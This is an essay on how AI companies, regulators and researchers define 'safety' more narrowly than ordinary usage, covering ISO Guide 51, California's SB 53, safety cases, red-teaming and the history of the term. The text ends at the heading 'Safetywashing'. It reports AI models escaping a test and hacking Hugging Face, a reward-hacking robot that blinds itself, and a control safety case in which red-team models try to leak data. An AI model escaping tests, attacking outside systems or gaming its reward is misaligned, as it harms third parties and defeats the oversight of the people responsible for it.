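# How AI companies define safety more narrowly than the word's ordinary meaning

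## The ordinary meaning of safety and how a definition can be narrower

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. People use the term for a field of research, a department in many AI companies and a subject of legislation, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. In everyday speech, something is safe if it is unlikely to hurt anyone. Companies that build AI models, or put them into products, often use narrower definitions, which a model can meet and still hurt someone. They may mean that a model will not help to kill large numbers of people, that it will not produce forbidden content, or that humans can still oversee it and switch it off.

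Merriam-Webster gives the main sense of *safety* as the condition of being safe from "undergoing or causing hurt, injury, or loss". For a machine, the important part is "causing". The entry does not limit the type of loss or its cause, so it covers a lost job as well as a broken leg, whether the cause was a fault or malice. In the ordinary sense, then, a machine is safe if it is unlikely to harm people or what they value, whatever the kind or cause of the harm. Deepak P. (2024) observes in *AI Safety* that people tend to call something safe when nothing unexpected or undesirable *visibly* happens. This is arguably a habit and not part of the word's meaning, since a gas leak is dangerous before anyone smells it, but it matters for software whose effects are hard to see.

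### Risk, and how much of it to tolerate

Engineers use a similar definition. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a guide for committees that write product standards. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), usually called Guide 51, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The wording has changed little since ISO/IEC (1990), which defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

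Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. It defines risk as a combination of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Likelihood includes people's exposure to the hazard, the chance that a harmful event then occurs, and their chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. The guide gives no formula for combining likelihood and severity. Suppose an app with ten million users gives a million of them a mild headache and kills ten. The headache is much more likely but much less severe, so ranking the two risks requires deciding how many headaches, if any number, would be as bad as one death.

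Every product contains hazards, according to ISO/IEC, so designers cannot remove all risk. A knife too blunt to cut a finger would also be too blunt to cut an onion. A chatbot that refuses every medical question will never give anyone a wrong dose, but it also cannot help a parent who needs the right one.

So asking whether something is safe means asking whether its remaining risk is tolerable, and someone has to judge that. Guide 51 ties the tolerable level to "the current values of society" in a given context, though it also allows cost and suitability for purpose to be considered. Some industries set a risk threshold, a level of risk above which someone must act. ISO/IEC also advise against using "safe" as a label where a plainer word will do. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet" because the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. An AI company that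 calls its model safe risks being misunderstood in the same way.

To meet this definition, designers identify the likely users, including children and others at greater risk, along with the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They look for hazards at every stage from installation to disposal and estimate the risk from each. They reduce any risk that is not tolerable, then repeat the process. To reduce a risk, they first change the design, then add guards, and only then give users information, since guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Rough equivalents for a chatbot (the comparison is not in Guide 51) would be training the model not to encourage self-harm, then adding a filter to catch replies that do. A warning under the text box would come last and could not replace either.

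Even the Guide 51 definition is narrower than the ordinary sense of safety. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) notes that in the dominant engineering tradition, only harm to health, property or the environment can make a system unsafe, and that "health" has mostly meant bodily damage and severe psychological injury. An unfair loan refusal is a loss in the dictionary sense, but it is hard to fit under Guide 51. AI companies did not invent narrow definitions, and such definitions are not wrong in themselves, since engineers need to know which harms they are responsible for. They become a problem when listeners assume the speaker is using the word in its ordinary sense.

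### Seven places to cut

The meaning of safety varies even more within AI research. A US National Science Foundation workshop found no single concise definition, and *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) groups the participants' meanings into safety with respect to the state of the system, to adversaries, and to the people who interact with the system. Comparing company policies requires finer distinctions. A definition's scope is the range of harms, causes, people, systems and stages of development it covers, and this scope can be narrowed in seven ways. Several of the examples below come from SB 53, a 2025 California law on "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones, because it defines its limits with numbers.

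Narrowing by severity is the easiest kind to see. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, or the risk of harm on a very large scale, and each law or policy sets its own threshold for that. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill puts the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives a financial alternative of at least $1 billion in damage. If a model contributed to 40 deaths in a hospital, the harm would fall below the first threshold.

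A definition can also exclude whole kinds of harm, however severe. Deepak P. gives the example of a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that track race or gender. She is clearly harmed, but she may never find out unless the system explains its decisions. The software may have run as its makers expected, and no hacker was involved. Under a definition that covers only malfunctions and attacks, the system would therefore be safe.

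A definition of safety can also be narrower because it covers only some causes of harm. Harm may come from an accident, from a person's misuse of the model, or from unintended aims that the model acquired in training. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes". That includes accidents and unintended aims, but if a poisoner asks the model for a recipe and gets one, the harm falls under security, a separate field. This may be a sensible way to divide work between specialists, but the person poisoned is harmed either way. Under Guide 51, by contrast, designers should deal with any misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour.

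A less obvious choice is whose harm counts. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who separated societal from individual risk. In modern usage, societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many people, and individual risk is one person's yearly chance of dying. Starr compared 365 people who each lose a day to disability with one person who loses a year. The total time lost is the same, but if each consecutive day harms a person more than the day before, the single lost year is worse. Someone who looks only at large events, or only at averages, can miss a product that works well for millions of people but seriously harms a few. A company also narrows whose harm counts, without saying so, when it tests a chatbot on healthy adults and then sells it to fourteen-year-olds.

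Testers also have to decide whether to examine the model alone or the whole product. The same model would pose different hazards in a homework helper that closes after each question than in a companion app that remembers the user and sends the first message every morning. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on system safety, the engineering discipline that identifies a system's hazards in its setting and reduces their risk to a tolerable level. Its core assumption is that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, so the analysis must include the context of use, the people affected and the institutions around them.

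A definition can also be narrower in when it applies. Developers test a model, have their own staff use it, and then may release it to the public. A policy that applies only from release doesn't cover damage the model does before then to the company's own servers or someone else's. SB 53 applies earlier, requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Guide 51 covers the whole period from design to disposal.

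Finally, SB 53 covers only models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computational operations. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models had needed less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that since June Anthropic has suggested a limit ten times lower.

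A harm counts as a safety issue only if it meets all seven conditions, so a definition that is broad on six of them can still exclude a harm because of the seventh.

### Four cases

The differences are easier to follow with the same few cases in view throughout.

In the *conversation case*, a user talks to a chatbot for weeks, the replies feed a delusion or depression, and the user comes to serious harm. This can happen without any single message looking alarming. A definition with a severity cut-off of 50 people would exclude this case, and a test that asks the bare model one question at a time would probably miss it.

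In the *lending case*, a model scores loan applications and treats equally creditworthy groups unequally. Nobody dies, each refusal looks routine, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions. The applicants who are treated worse have suffered a loss in the ordinary sense, but it probably isn't among the harms Guide 51 lists. Fearnley and Habli count biased loan decisions among the issues that entered AI safety from outside the engineering tradition.

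An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, with little human direction. In the *agent case*, which happened in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 was in force but did not cover the incident. The Future of Privacy Forum lists cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention among the dangers the law addresses, but according to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident was excluded by the law's computing threshold, which limits the models it covers. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

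In the last case, the *pathogen case*, a model gives someone the expert help they need to make a dangerous virus or bacterium. The possible death toll is high enough to meet any severity threshold, and SB 53 explicitly lists expert-level help with biological weapons. But a definition limited to unintended outcomes might still exclude this case, because the person asking intends the harm.

### Redefining safety, promising less and breaking a promise

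A narrow definition does not by itself show that a company has broken a commitment. Critics of AI companies often treat three kinds of conduct as one, though each calls for different evidence and deserves a different degree of blame. Suppose a company's policy reads: "Before release we will test every model for help with biological weapons and for manipulation of users, and we will not release a model that fails."

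If the next version of the policy drops manipulation from the list, the company has *redefined* safety. The policy covers fewer harms, but its promise about weapons is as firm as before. If the list stays the same but "will not release" becomes "will consider the results before releasing", the company has made a *weaker promise* about the same harms. If the text doesn't change but the company skips the tests or releases a model that failed them, it has *broken* its promise.

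Anyone with both versions of a document can compare them to show that a company redefined safety or weakened a commitment. Showing that a company broke a promise requires evidence of what it did, which outsiders often lack. The moral difference is just as large. A company may redefine safety openly and for good reasons, for instance because another policy now covers manipulation, but it is hard to think of a comparable excuse for secretly skipping a test.

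Some changes are hard to classify under these descriptions. If the company makes the weapons test easier to pass, it weakens its promise without changing the subject. If it announces that only weapons able to kill more than a thousand people will count, it has moved the severity cut-off, which is a redefinition, although a reader may feel that the two changes have much the same effect. A company whose definition was narrow from the start has made none of these changes, so any complaint against it must be that it let people believe "safety" meant more. Harm doesn't prove a breach either, because an incident outside a law's scope violates no duty under that law, as in the California agent case.

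### Who holds which view

Critics from the safety engineering tradition, including Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, hold that the AI industry took an established term and stripped it of its meaning. Researchers on catastrophic risk, who worry mainly about AI that causes mass death or escapes human control, have nearly the opposite complaint, that newcomers diluted a word that used to refer to the gravest dangers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include all work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias and privacy as much as work on terrorism. Fearnley and Habli trace how the word's meaning has widened, but decline to judge whether that is progress.

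AI companies use the word "safety" in at least two ways. Frontier developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on severe risks from their most capable models, and defend a limited definition of safety for that purpose. Their trust-and-safety teams write and enforce the rules on what users may do and what content may appear, and they mostly treat safety as following those rules. Governments and courts use their own definitions, which can bind a company regardless of what it meant by the word.

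## The safety engineers' view that an established term has been emptied

Engineers assessed the safety of reactors and aircraft long before companies released chatbots, and some of them believe AI companies have adopted their vocabulary without doing the work it refers to. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They wrote in April 2025, mainly about military uses of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks, but much of their evidence about terminology comes from commercial developers' published policies. They also warn that low standards in defence will spread, because military and civilian engineers borrow from each other.

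Others, including Dobbe in 2022, had already made parts of this complaint. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2023), Raji and Dobbe examined real incidents and concluded that the field's vocabulary, which centred on systems departing from their designers' intent, was too narrow to explain how deployed systems fail. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) separated safety from alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend. It also borrowed the operational design domain, a written description of the conditions a system is built for, from self-driving cars. Khlaaf and Myers West now fault both 2023 works, among others, for not first asking how safe is safe enough.

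### Who measures a risk and who accepts it

Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. They read Starr as giving two jobs to different people. Engineers estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. In a democracy, elected representatives and regulators decide whether the public should accept that risk, which is a question about values. Starr saw it as a sign of autocracy when technical experts make that decision too. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies now do both jobs.

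Starr's own writing supports the division of labour. In an article reprinted in *Risk* (Kunreuther 1982), Starr and Chris Whipple ask to whom an "acceptable" risk is acceptable. They answer that approval by Congress makes a method of deciding legitimate, but that only a public consensus can sustain it. In the same collection, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg adds that setting a standard is a political act even when everyone knows the risk exactly. The United States chose a speed limit of 55 miles per hour without deriving it from a cost-benefit calculation, although a lower limit would have saved more lives.

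The argument is weaker where it turns to Starr's distinction between societal and individual risk. Khlaaf and Myers West report Starr's view that autocracies and armies give too much weight to societal risk, while democracies consider both. They see the same imbalance in American talk of an AI race with China, which weighs probable harm to particular soldiers and civilians against national advantage. But a country's political system is a poor predictor of its safety standards. Weinberg found that Soviet and American radiation limits were much alike. Soviet microwave limits were stricter, but Soviet reactors had no containment vessels until recently, while American reactors had always had them.

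Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, also suggested a numerical upper limit on risk of 10^-4 deaths per person per year, about the level of the everyday risks that people normally accept. Designers would aim much lower, at 10^-8, to allow for errors in their estimates. Khlaaf and Myers West quote both figures but equate 10^-8 with 0.1 deaths a year per million people, when the correct figure is 0.01. The same mismatch appears in Starr's 1981 abstract, so they copied it accurately. The exponent is probably right, because Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, also record Starr's goal as 10^-8. Among a million people, the upper limit would mean about 100 deaths a year, and the design target would mean one death a century rather than the one a decade implied by the misprint.

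Solomon and Nelson, writing for the research organisation RAND, reviewed about 90 safety criteria proposed for nuclear power over the previous ten years and found little consensus, which makes it hard to call these thresholds established. The proposed limits on how often a reactor core might melt differed by a factor of 9,000. Solomon and Nelson suspected that the gap between Starr's two figures was wide enough to cancel the benefit of having a number. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was licensing plants on "reasonable assurance" of public safety and had not yet said what that meant in figures. In 1969 Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, had described society as balancing benefits against accidental deaths through trial, error and correction.

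Industry also took part, so the history is messier than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest when they credit broad democratic deliberation. Reactor vendors were among those proposing criteria, and Starr by then worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body. But the nuclear industry faced a public regulator that could refuse a licence whatever number a vendor preferred. American AI developers had no comparable regulator when Khlaaf and Myers West wrote, and this part of their complaint does not depend on whether the nuclear numbers were agreed.

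### What a target looks like in practice

Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce the scale of Safety Integrity Levels to show what they think AI policies lack. Engineers use the scale to grade a protective function, such as an emergency valve, by how often it fails on a "demand", an occasion when it needs to act.

| Level | Works on | Fails on | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | more than 99.99% of demands | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
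| 3 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 99% to 99.9% | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 90% to 99% | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |

Suppose a chemical tank would overflow ten times a year if nothing stopped it, and a shut-off valve meets level 2. The valve fails on between one demand in 1,000 and one in 100, so the tank overflows between once a century and once a decade. Now suppose the regulator tolerates one spill every 50 years. Without the valve, the tank would overflow 500 times in that period, so the valve may fail on at most one demand in 500. Some level 2 valves meet that limit, but one that fails on one demand in 100 does not. The engineers can calculate the limit only because the regulator has already decided that one spill in 50 years is tolerable.

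The same arithmetic works for a chatbot, within limits. If a model drafts 10,000 replies a week that encourage self-harm, a level 2 filter that checks each one would let through between 10 and 100. A filter's failure rate might even be easier to measure than a reactor's. Weinberg pointed out that nobody can build enough reactors to observe how often they fail, whereas a company can test a filter on 3,000 replies in an afternoon. If the filter catches every one, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate on replies of that kind is below about 0.1%.

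The phrase "replies of that kind" is hard to apply to either case. In the conversation case there may be no single reply for the filter to catch, and in the pathogen case the person asking will try again. If a safeguard fails on 0.5% of independent attempts, someone who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works. A failure rate measured on ordinary users is therefore a poor guide to how often determined ones will succeed, and a developer who quoted a Safety Integrity Level for a safeguard against terrorists would be claiming more than the tests could support.

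### Intent in place of hazards

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have shifted the focus of safety from hazards to alignment and "capabilities", meaning tests of what a model could do if misused or acting on its own initiative. They say both concern the intentions of a person or a system, while safety engineers also ask what happens when a system does what everyone intended.

An AI assistant that helps nurses work out doses could have no harmful goals, refuse every request about poisons, and still contribute to a dosing error. If it reports a dose in milligrams and the ward's software reads the number as micrograms, the patient gets a thousandth of the medicine she needs. No alignment score or capability test would reveal this hazard, because it lies in the connection between the two systems. Khlaaf and Myers West give a real example from war. An Israeli military algorithm used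 mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target. It didn't account for phones that were switched off or children who had none, so it could have counted phones perfectly and still missed civilians.

Khlaaf and Myers West believe confusion over the word "safety" has already affected policy. The US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence. They say it tested general capabilities instead of applying established military methods, and was succeeded by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in February 2025 that the AI future would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety". They reply that power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering. A politician could hardly have set safety against reliability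 if the word had kept its engineering meaning.

This criticism is hard to answer when it is aimed at companies that offer alignment scores as proof that a product is safe. It goes too far if it means that capability tests have nothing to do with safety. Guide 51 itself covers foreseeable misuse, and judging how dangerous misuse would be requires knowing what a model can do. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that systematic safety thinking can make capability tests more useful.

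They also dismiss as speculative the idea that models might do harm on their own initiative. That position was more reasonable in April 2025 than it has been since the agent case. An engineer listing an AI agent's hazards today would have to include the agent's own choices, whether or not "intent" is the right word for them.

### Safety cases and red-teaming

The dispute is most technical over the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators often base their approval on one. For the dosing assistant, the case might begin with the claim that it will cause a dangerous dosing error less than once in a million prescriptions on the adult wards of one hospital. Engineers then look for ways the claim could be false. In a fault tree, they start from the error and work back to the combinations of failures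 that could cause it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they start from each component, suppose it fails, and trace the consequences. They link tests and design changes to each possibility. Reviewers can add "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the argument, which the engineers have to answer.

Khlaaf and Myers West object to how Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" in its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework includes a robustness target "set based on a safety case". They think this is backwards, because a public decision should set the threshold and the safety case should then show that the system meets it. A company that bases the target on its own safety case can choose one that its system will meet. They also criticize the framework for listing the safety case among its mitigations, when engineers use it to find which hazards need mitigating.

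DeepMind's wording can be read in a way that safety engineers should accept. In the tank example, the engineers derived the valve's target, one failure in 500 demands, from an argument about the whole tank, and a developer could derive a filter's target from an argument about the whole product in the same way. But the tank argument started from a tolerable rate of spills. Khlaaf and Myers West found no equivalent starting point in the frameworks they examined, so they object mainly to the missing threshold and less to the order of the steps.

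Their second target is the "affirmative case", a phrase they trace to company policies including Anthropic's of September 2023. In an affirmative case, a developer argues that its models will not, on their own, try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that nobody has attached a probability to this claim or defined "undermine", "autonomously" or "catastrophe". A hospital can find out that the claim about the assistant was false by counting its dosing errors, but it is much less clear whether the models in the agent case "strategically undermined" safety measures or just pursued a task past a barrier, and a developer could defend either answer afterwards.

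The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed more obviously. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, the word usually means trying to get harmful output from a model so that developers can improve its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West say the closest engineering term would be boundary testing or stress testing, in which testers try extreme inputs to find unknown ways a system can fail. They add that AI red-teamers rarely specify the setting in which a harmful output would matter, and that the resulting safeguards have proved brittle.

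Cybersecurity had already borrowed the term "red-teaming" from military war games, so borrowing it again does no harm in itself. But when a company says it has red-teamed its product, a reader who knows the older meaning may wrongly assume that someone tested whether the company's staff would notice and stop an attack. Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about military officials responsible for managing risk, who might approve a system because its paperwork uses familiar terms. Their warning is plausible, but they do not document an approval that went wrong in this way.

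### How far the replies succeed

The same general-purpose model may help with homework, contracts and drug dosing, and its developer cannot draw a fault tree for every use. This is an obvious objection to the engineers' view, but Khlaaf and Myers West see it as a reason not to make general safety claims at all. They consider "this model is safe" the same kind of mistake as certifying vehicles in general. Aviation authorities instead certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

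In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2024), McDermid, Jia and Habli, who come from safety engineering, distinguish downstream work, which examines a system where people use it, from upstream work, which examines what a general model could do anywhere, such as explain how to make a bomb. The reply succeeds in the pathogen case, because the danger is present wherever the model is used and an upstream test is therefore appropriate. It fails in the conversation case, because a company that runs its own chatbot knows roughly who its users are, how long they talk and what the product remembers about them. The company can analyse the hazards of that setting however many other uses the underlying model has.

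Researchers have also begun to write safety cases for advanced AI that look much more like the traditional kind. Korbak and colleagues published *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* in January 2025, three months before the charge of revisionism. They imagine an agent working inside an AI company and argue that it will not leak sensitive information. The evidence would come from a test in which a red team builds models that try to leak data from a stand-in for the real environment. The conclusion depends on three claims: that the red team brought out the model's full capabilities, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developers estimate the probability of a leak cautiously from the test results. A critic can dispute each claim separately, as with a conventional safety case.

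This sketch shows how the method could fit frontier AI, but it describes an imaginary agent and is a long way from a case that a regulator has accepted. It does not answer the objection about thresholds, because somebody still has to decide what probability of a leak is tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and colleagues, makes general safety arguments easier to check, but say that it too lacks concrete thresholds. AI researchers had at least discussed thresholds by then. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites the American nuclear safety goals and work on the rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable".

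A company might set its own threshold and call a model safe enough if it makes fewer mistakes than the average person doing the same job. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this for defence, arguing that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. Their point also applies outside defence, because a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same morning, while the mistakes of a thousand doctors would vary. Still, human performance seems relevant to what a society should tolerate. If a model replaces a night-shift doctor who was making more errors, the patients are better off, even if the model's errors are stranger.

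The reply that engineering methods miss harms without precedent is only half right. Nuclear engineers had no record of meltdowns when they began, and they developed probabilistic analysis partly to estimate accidents that had never happened. Their estimates were not very stable, however. The official study WASH-1400 gave a best estimate of one core melt in 20,000 years of operating a reactor. By 1982, Solomon and Nelson report, estimates were between one in 2,500 and one in 1,250, roughly ten times higher. Engineers can also measure the failure rates of a reactor's pumps and valves one by one, and nobody can yet do the same for the parts of a large model. Khlaaf and Myers West call the number of risks that AI systems pose "intractable", which is hard to reconcile with their demand for the kind of quantified risk reduction in the table. Developers therefore have a fair excuse for not giving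 a single failure rate for a model, but not for leaving out the list of hazards or deciding alone how much risk other people should bear.

The engineers' definition also differs from the ordinary one. Khlaaf and Myers West define safety as preventing undesirable or hazardous effects on a system's surroundings, typically to protect human lives, the environment "or even military assets". In their account, good testing of a weapon prevents casualties while "maximizing the destruction of intended adversaries" within the laws of war, so a missile that kills everyone it is aimed at can still count as safe. Like the definition in Guide 51, theirs also fits the lending case poorly. Some philosophers object to treating AI safety as engineering at all, but Khlaaf and Myers West do recognize part of the problem, since they want public bodies to decide "to whom safety is afforded" as well as how much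 risk to allow.

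## The catastrophic-risk researchers' view that the word was diluted

Safety engineers think the AI industry took the word "safety" from them. Researchers who fear that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity have a similar complaint about the term "AI safety". In their account, it referred only to that danger until companies selling chatbots began using it for politeness, unbiased images and lists of forbidden topics. They are making a claim about what the term originally meant and a claim that the broader use does harm, and either could be true without the other.

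### From superintelligence to cleaning robots

The fear that machines will escape human control is older than the phrase "AI safety". Moore and Gottlieb, in *Alignment*, quote Alan Turing's view that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, finds the same worry in a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the fear its best-known modern form. Overthink's podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* retells Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI seizes every resource it can use and kills people in the process, without any ill will.

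David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who has long belonged to the community worried about extinction, says that community adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks the choice was partly tactical, because the term also covered things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing, which made the whole subject sound more respectable. If he is right, the people who now complain that the word was diluted contributed to the dilution early on.

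The main document of that period is Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with turning the concerns of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the subject, into a technical agenda. But Amodei and colleagues changed the topic as they did so. They wrote about accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design, and illustrated five kinds with an imaginary cleaning robot:

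- The robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it cannot see any mess (reward hacking).
- It can't ask people about every object, so it may throw out something they wanted (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a new mopping strategy and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It uses harsh factory chemicals in an office (distributional shift).

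Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and his colleagues wrote that people could discuss such accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". They called Bostrom's circle the "Futurist Community" and contrasted its work with their own, though they expected their research to help with long-term risks too. They listed privacy, fairness and abuse as "related problems in safety" and left them to others. Their definition was limited by the cause of harm rather than its severity, so it includes a broken vase but excludes the pathogen case, which is deliberate misuse.

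For years, technical work seldom discussed extinction directly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Krueger co-wrote, says its authors knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk at length. Yet *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) says the field looked into wider social questions only where humanity's survival was at stake. Both meanings of "safety" were evidently in use at once, and a researcher could work on a robot's behavior while worrying about human extinction.

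Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gives a third version of the history. She told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that the foundational work "always included a broad definition of safety". In Nelson's view, academics and trust-and-safety teams began this work, and the British government's AI Safety Institute then tried to narrow it to advanced systems. Albergotti instead reports that a small group worried about catastrophe used the term "AI safety" for most of the preceding decade, while researchers on bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. Shazeda Ahmed, a sociologically minded critic of the extinction-focused community, says on Overthink that work on bias went on for years before that community existed under that name. Nelson therefore seems right about how old the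 work is, but it is less clear that people called it safety at the time.

### Different names for different problems

Speaking to Albergotti, Yudkowsky asked for different names for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and the project of getting banks' AIs to make fair loans. He argued that the two risks differ, so people should think about them differently. That argument doesn't depend on who used the word first. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risks, similarly said that someone talking about deepfakes should say "deepfakes".

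This is sensible up to a point. An expert on loan data may know nothing about whether a model would resist being switched off, and testing for one problem reveals little about the other. Albergotti adds a comparison with the US workplace safety agency, which nobody expects to retrain laid-off workers or cut carbon emissions. But that agency deals with broken ankles as well as explosions that kill fifty people. The comparison therefore supports dividing the work by kind of harm, but not reserving "safety" for the most severe harms.

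Yudkowsky also guessed that bias researchers were broadening every term for work on preventing extinction because they wanted to stop that work. Albergotti's article contains no evidence of this motive beyond Yudkowsky's remark that most of these researchers are scornful of extinction risk. People can also broaden a word because they sincerely think it covers the problem they work on.

In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started a company called Safe Superintelligence. He said the "safe" in its name meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. The contrast conveys how much more serious a disaster is than a rude reply, but it is less helpful as a definition. Nuclear safety includes limiting each worker's radiation exposure as well as preventing meltdowns,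 and it involves an outside regulator. Sutskever's company promised insulation from commercial pressure, which removes one reason to take risks but still leaves the company to judge its own risks.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI from destroying humanity, has defined "safe" numerically. Following Yudkowsky, he counts an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, as safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. With about eight billion people alive, a system at that limit would give the average person at least a one in 16 chance of dying. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one in 10,000 a year.

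Soares uses the definition to mark how hard the problem is, not to suggest that anyone should tolerate this level of risk. Soares expects that a developer who could get the risk of a useful AGI down to 50% could then get it much lower, and compares this to improving a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. An engineer can run the circuit repeatedly and take the majority answer, although nobody could do that with a deployment that might kill everyone the first time. The definition also requires the system to be powerful enough to matter, since today's models would otherwise pass easily. A system that helped a terrorist kill a million people could still count as safe under this definition. Soares dislikes the word "safety", partly because it suggests that a harmless but useless machine would be a success, and prefers "alignment".

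### Why the replacements drifted

The community has tried several terms, including "alignment" and, earlier, the distinction between "long-term" and "short-term" safety. Krueger objects that this distinction assumed the extinction risk was far away. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to both labels because loss of control might cause serious harm within a decade and bias will be around for the foreseeable future. They add that "short-term" can sound belittling, as if the people who work on discrimination were short-sighted. The distinction's problem was that it contained a forecast that came to look wrong, not that others had taken it over.

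The meaning of "alignment" drifted because alignment techniques became useful. Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that the word originally referred to the problem of making an AI want what its users want, so that they could safely delegate to it. Most AI researchers were not thinking about this problem then, and many doubted that it was real or found it silly. That changed with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from before ChatGPT. It could correctly continue a list of fruits with their French names, but it did not follow instructions. Alignment techniques turned models like this into products anyone could use, and researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting a model to do what people want.

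Performing a task well is different from having good aims. A model may fail because it doesn't know how to do the task, and it may succeed without having good aims. Krueger's larger worry is that "our model is aligned" often means only that the model seems aligned to its developers, because nobody has a reliable way to check. The examples of misalignment have also changed. *What is AI alignment?* (Jones, 2024), written for a course that trains people to enter the field, counts image generators that exacerbate stereotypes as misaligned. Bristow and colleagues dislike this usage for the opposite reason from Krueger's. They consider "misalignment" a euphemism when a biased system has damaged someone's credit score.

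ARCHES used "existential safety", a phrase Krueger says people popularised specifically to resist the dilution of "AI safety". The phrase is harder to misunderstand, but people can still dispute what counts as existential. Wang quotes Vice President Kamala Harris, who at the time of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 asked of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, "is that not existential for her?" Forum users also tried "notkilleveryoneism", and by April 2023 they were discussing whether it sounded dumb. Krueger now finds that many people have gone back to saying "AI safety" when they mean the existential kind. Krueger also recalls a researcher who claimed to do alignment but "not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

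### Safetywashing

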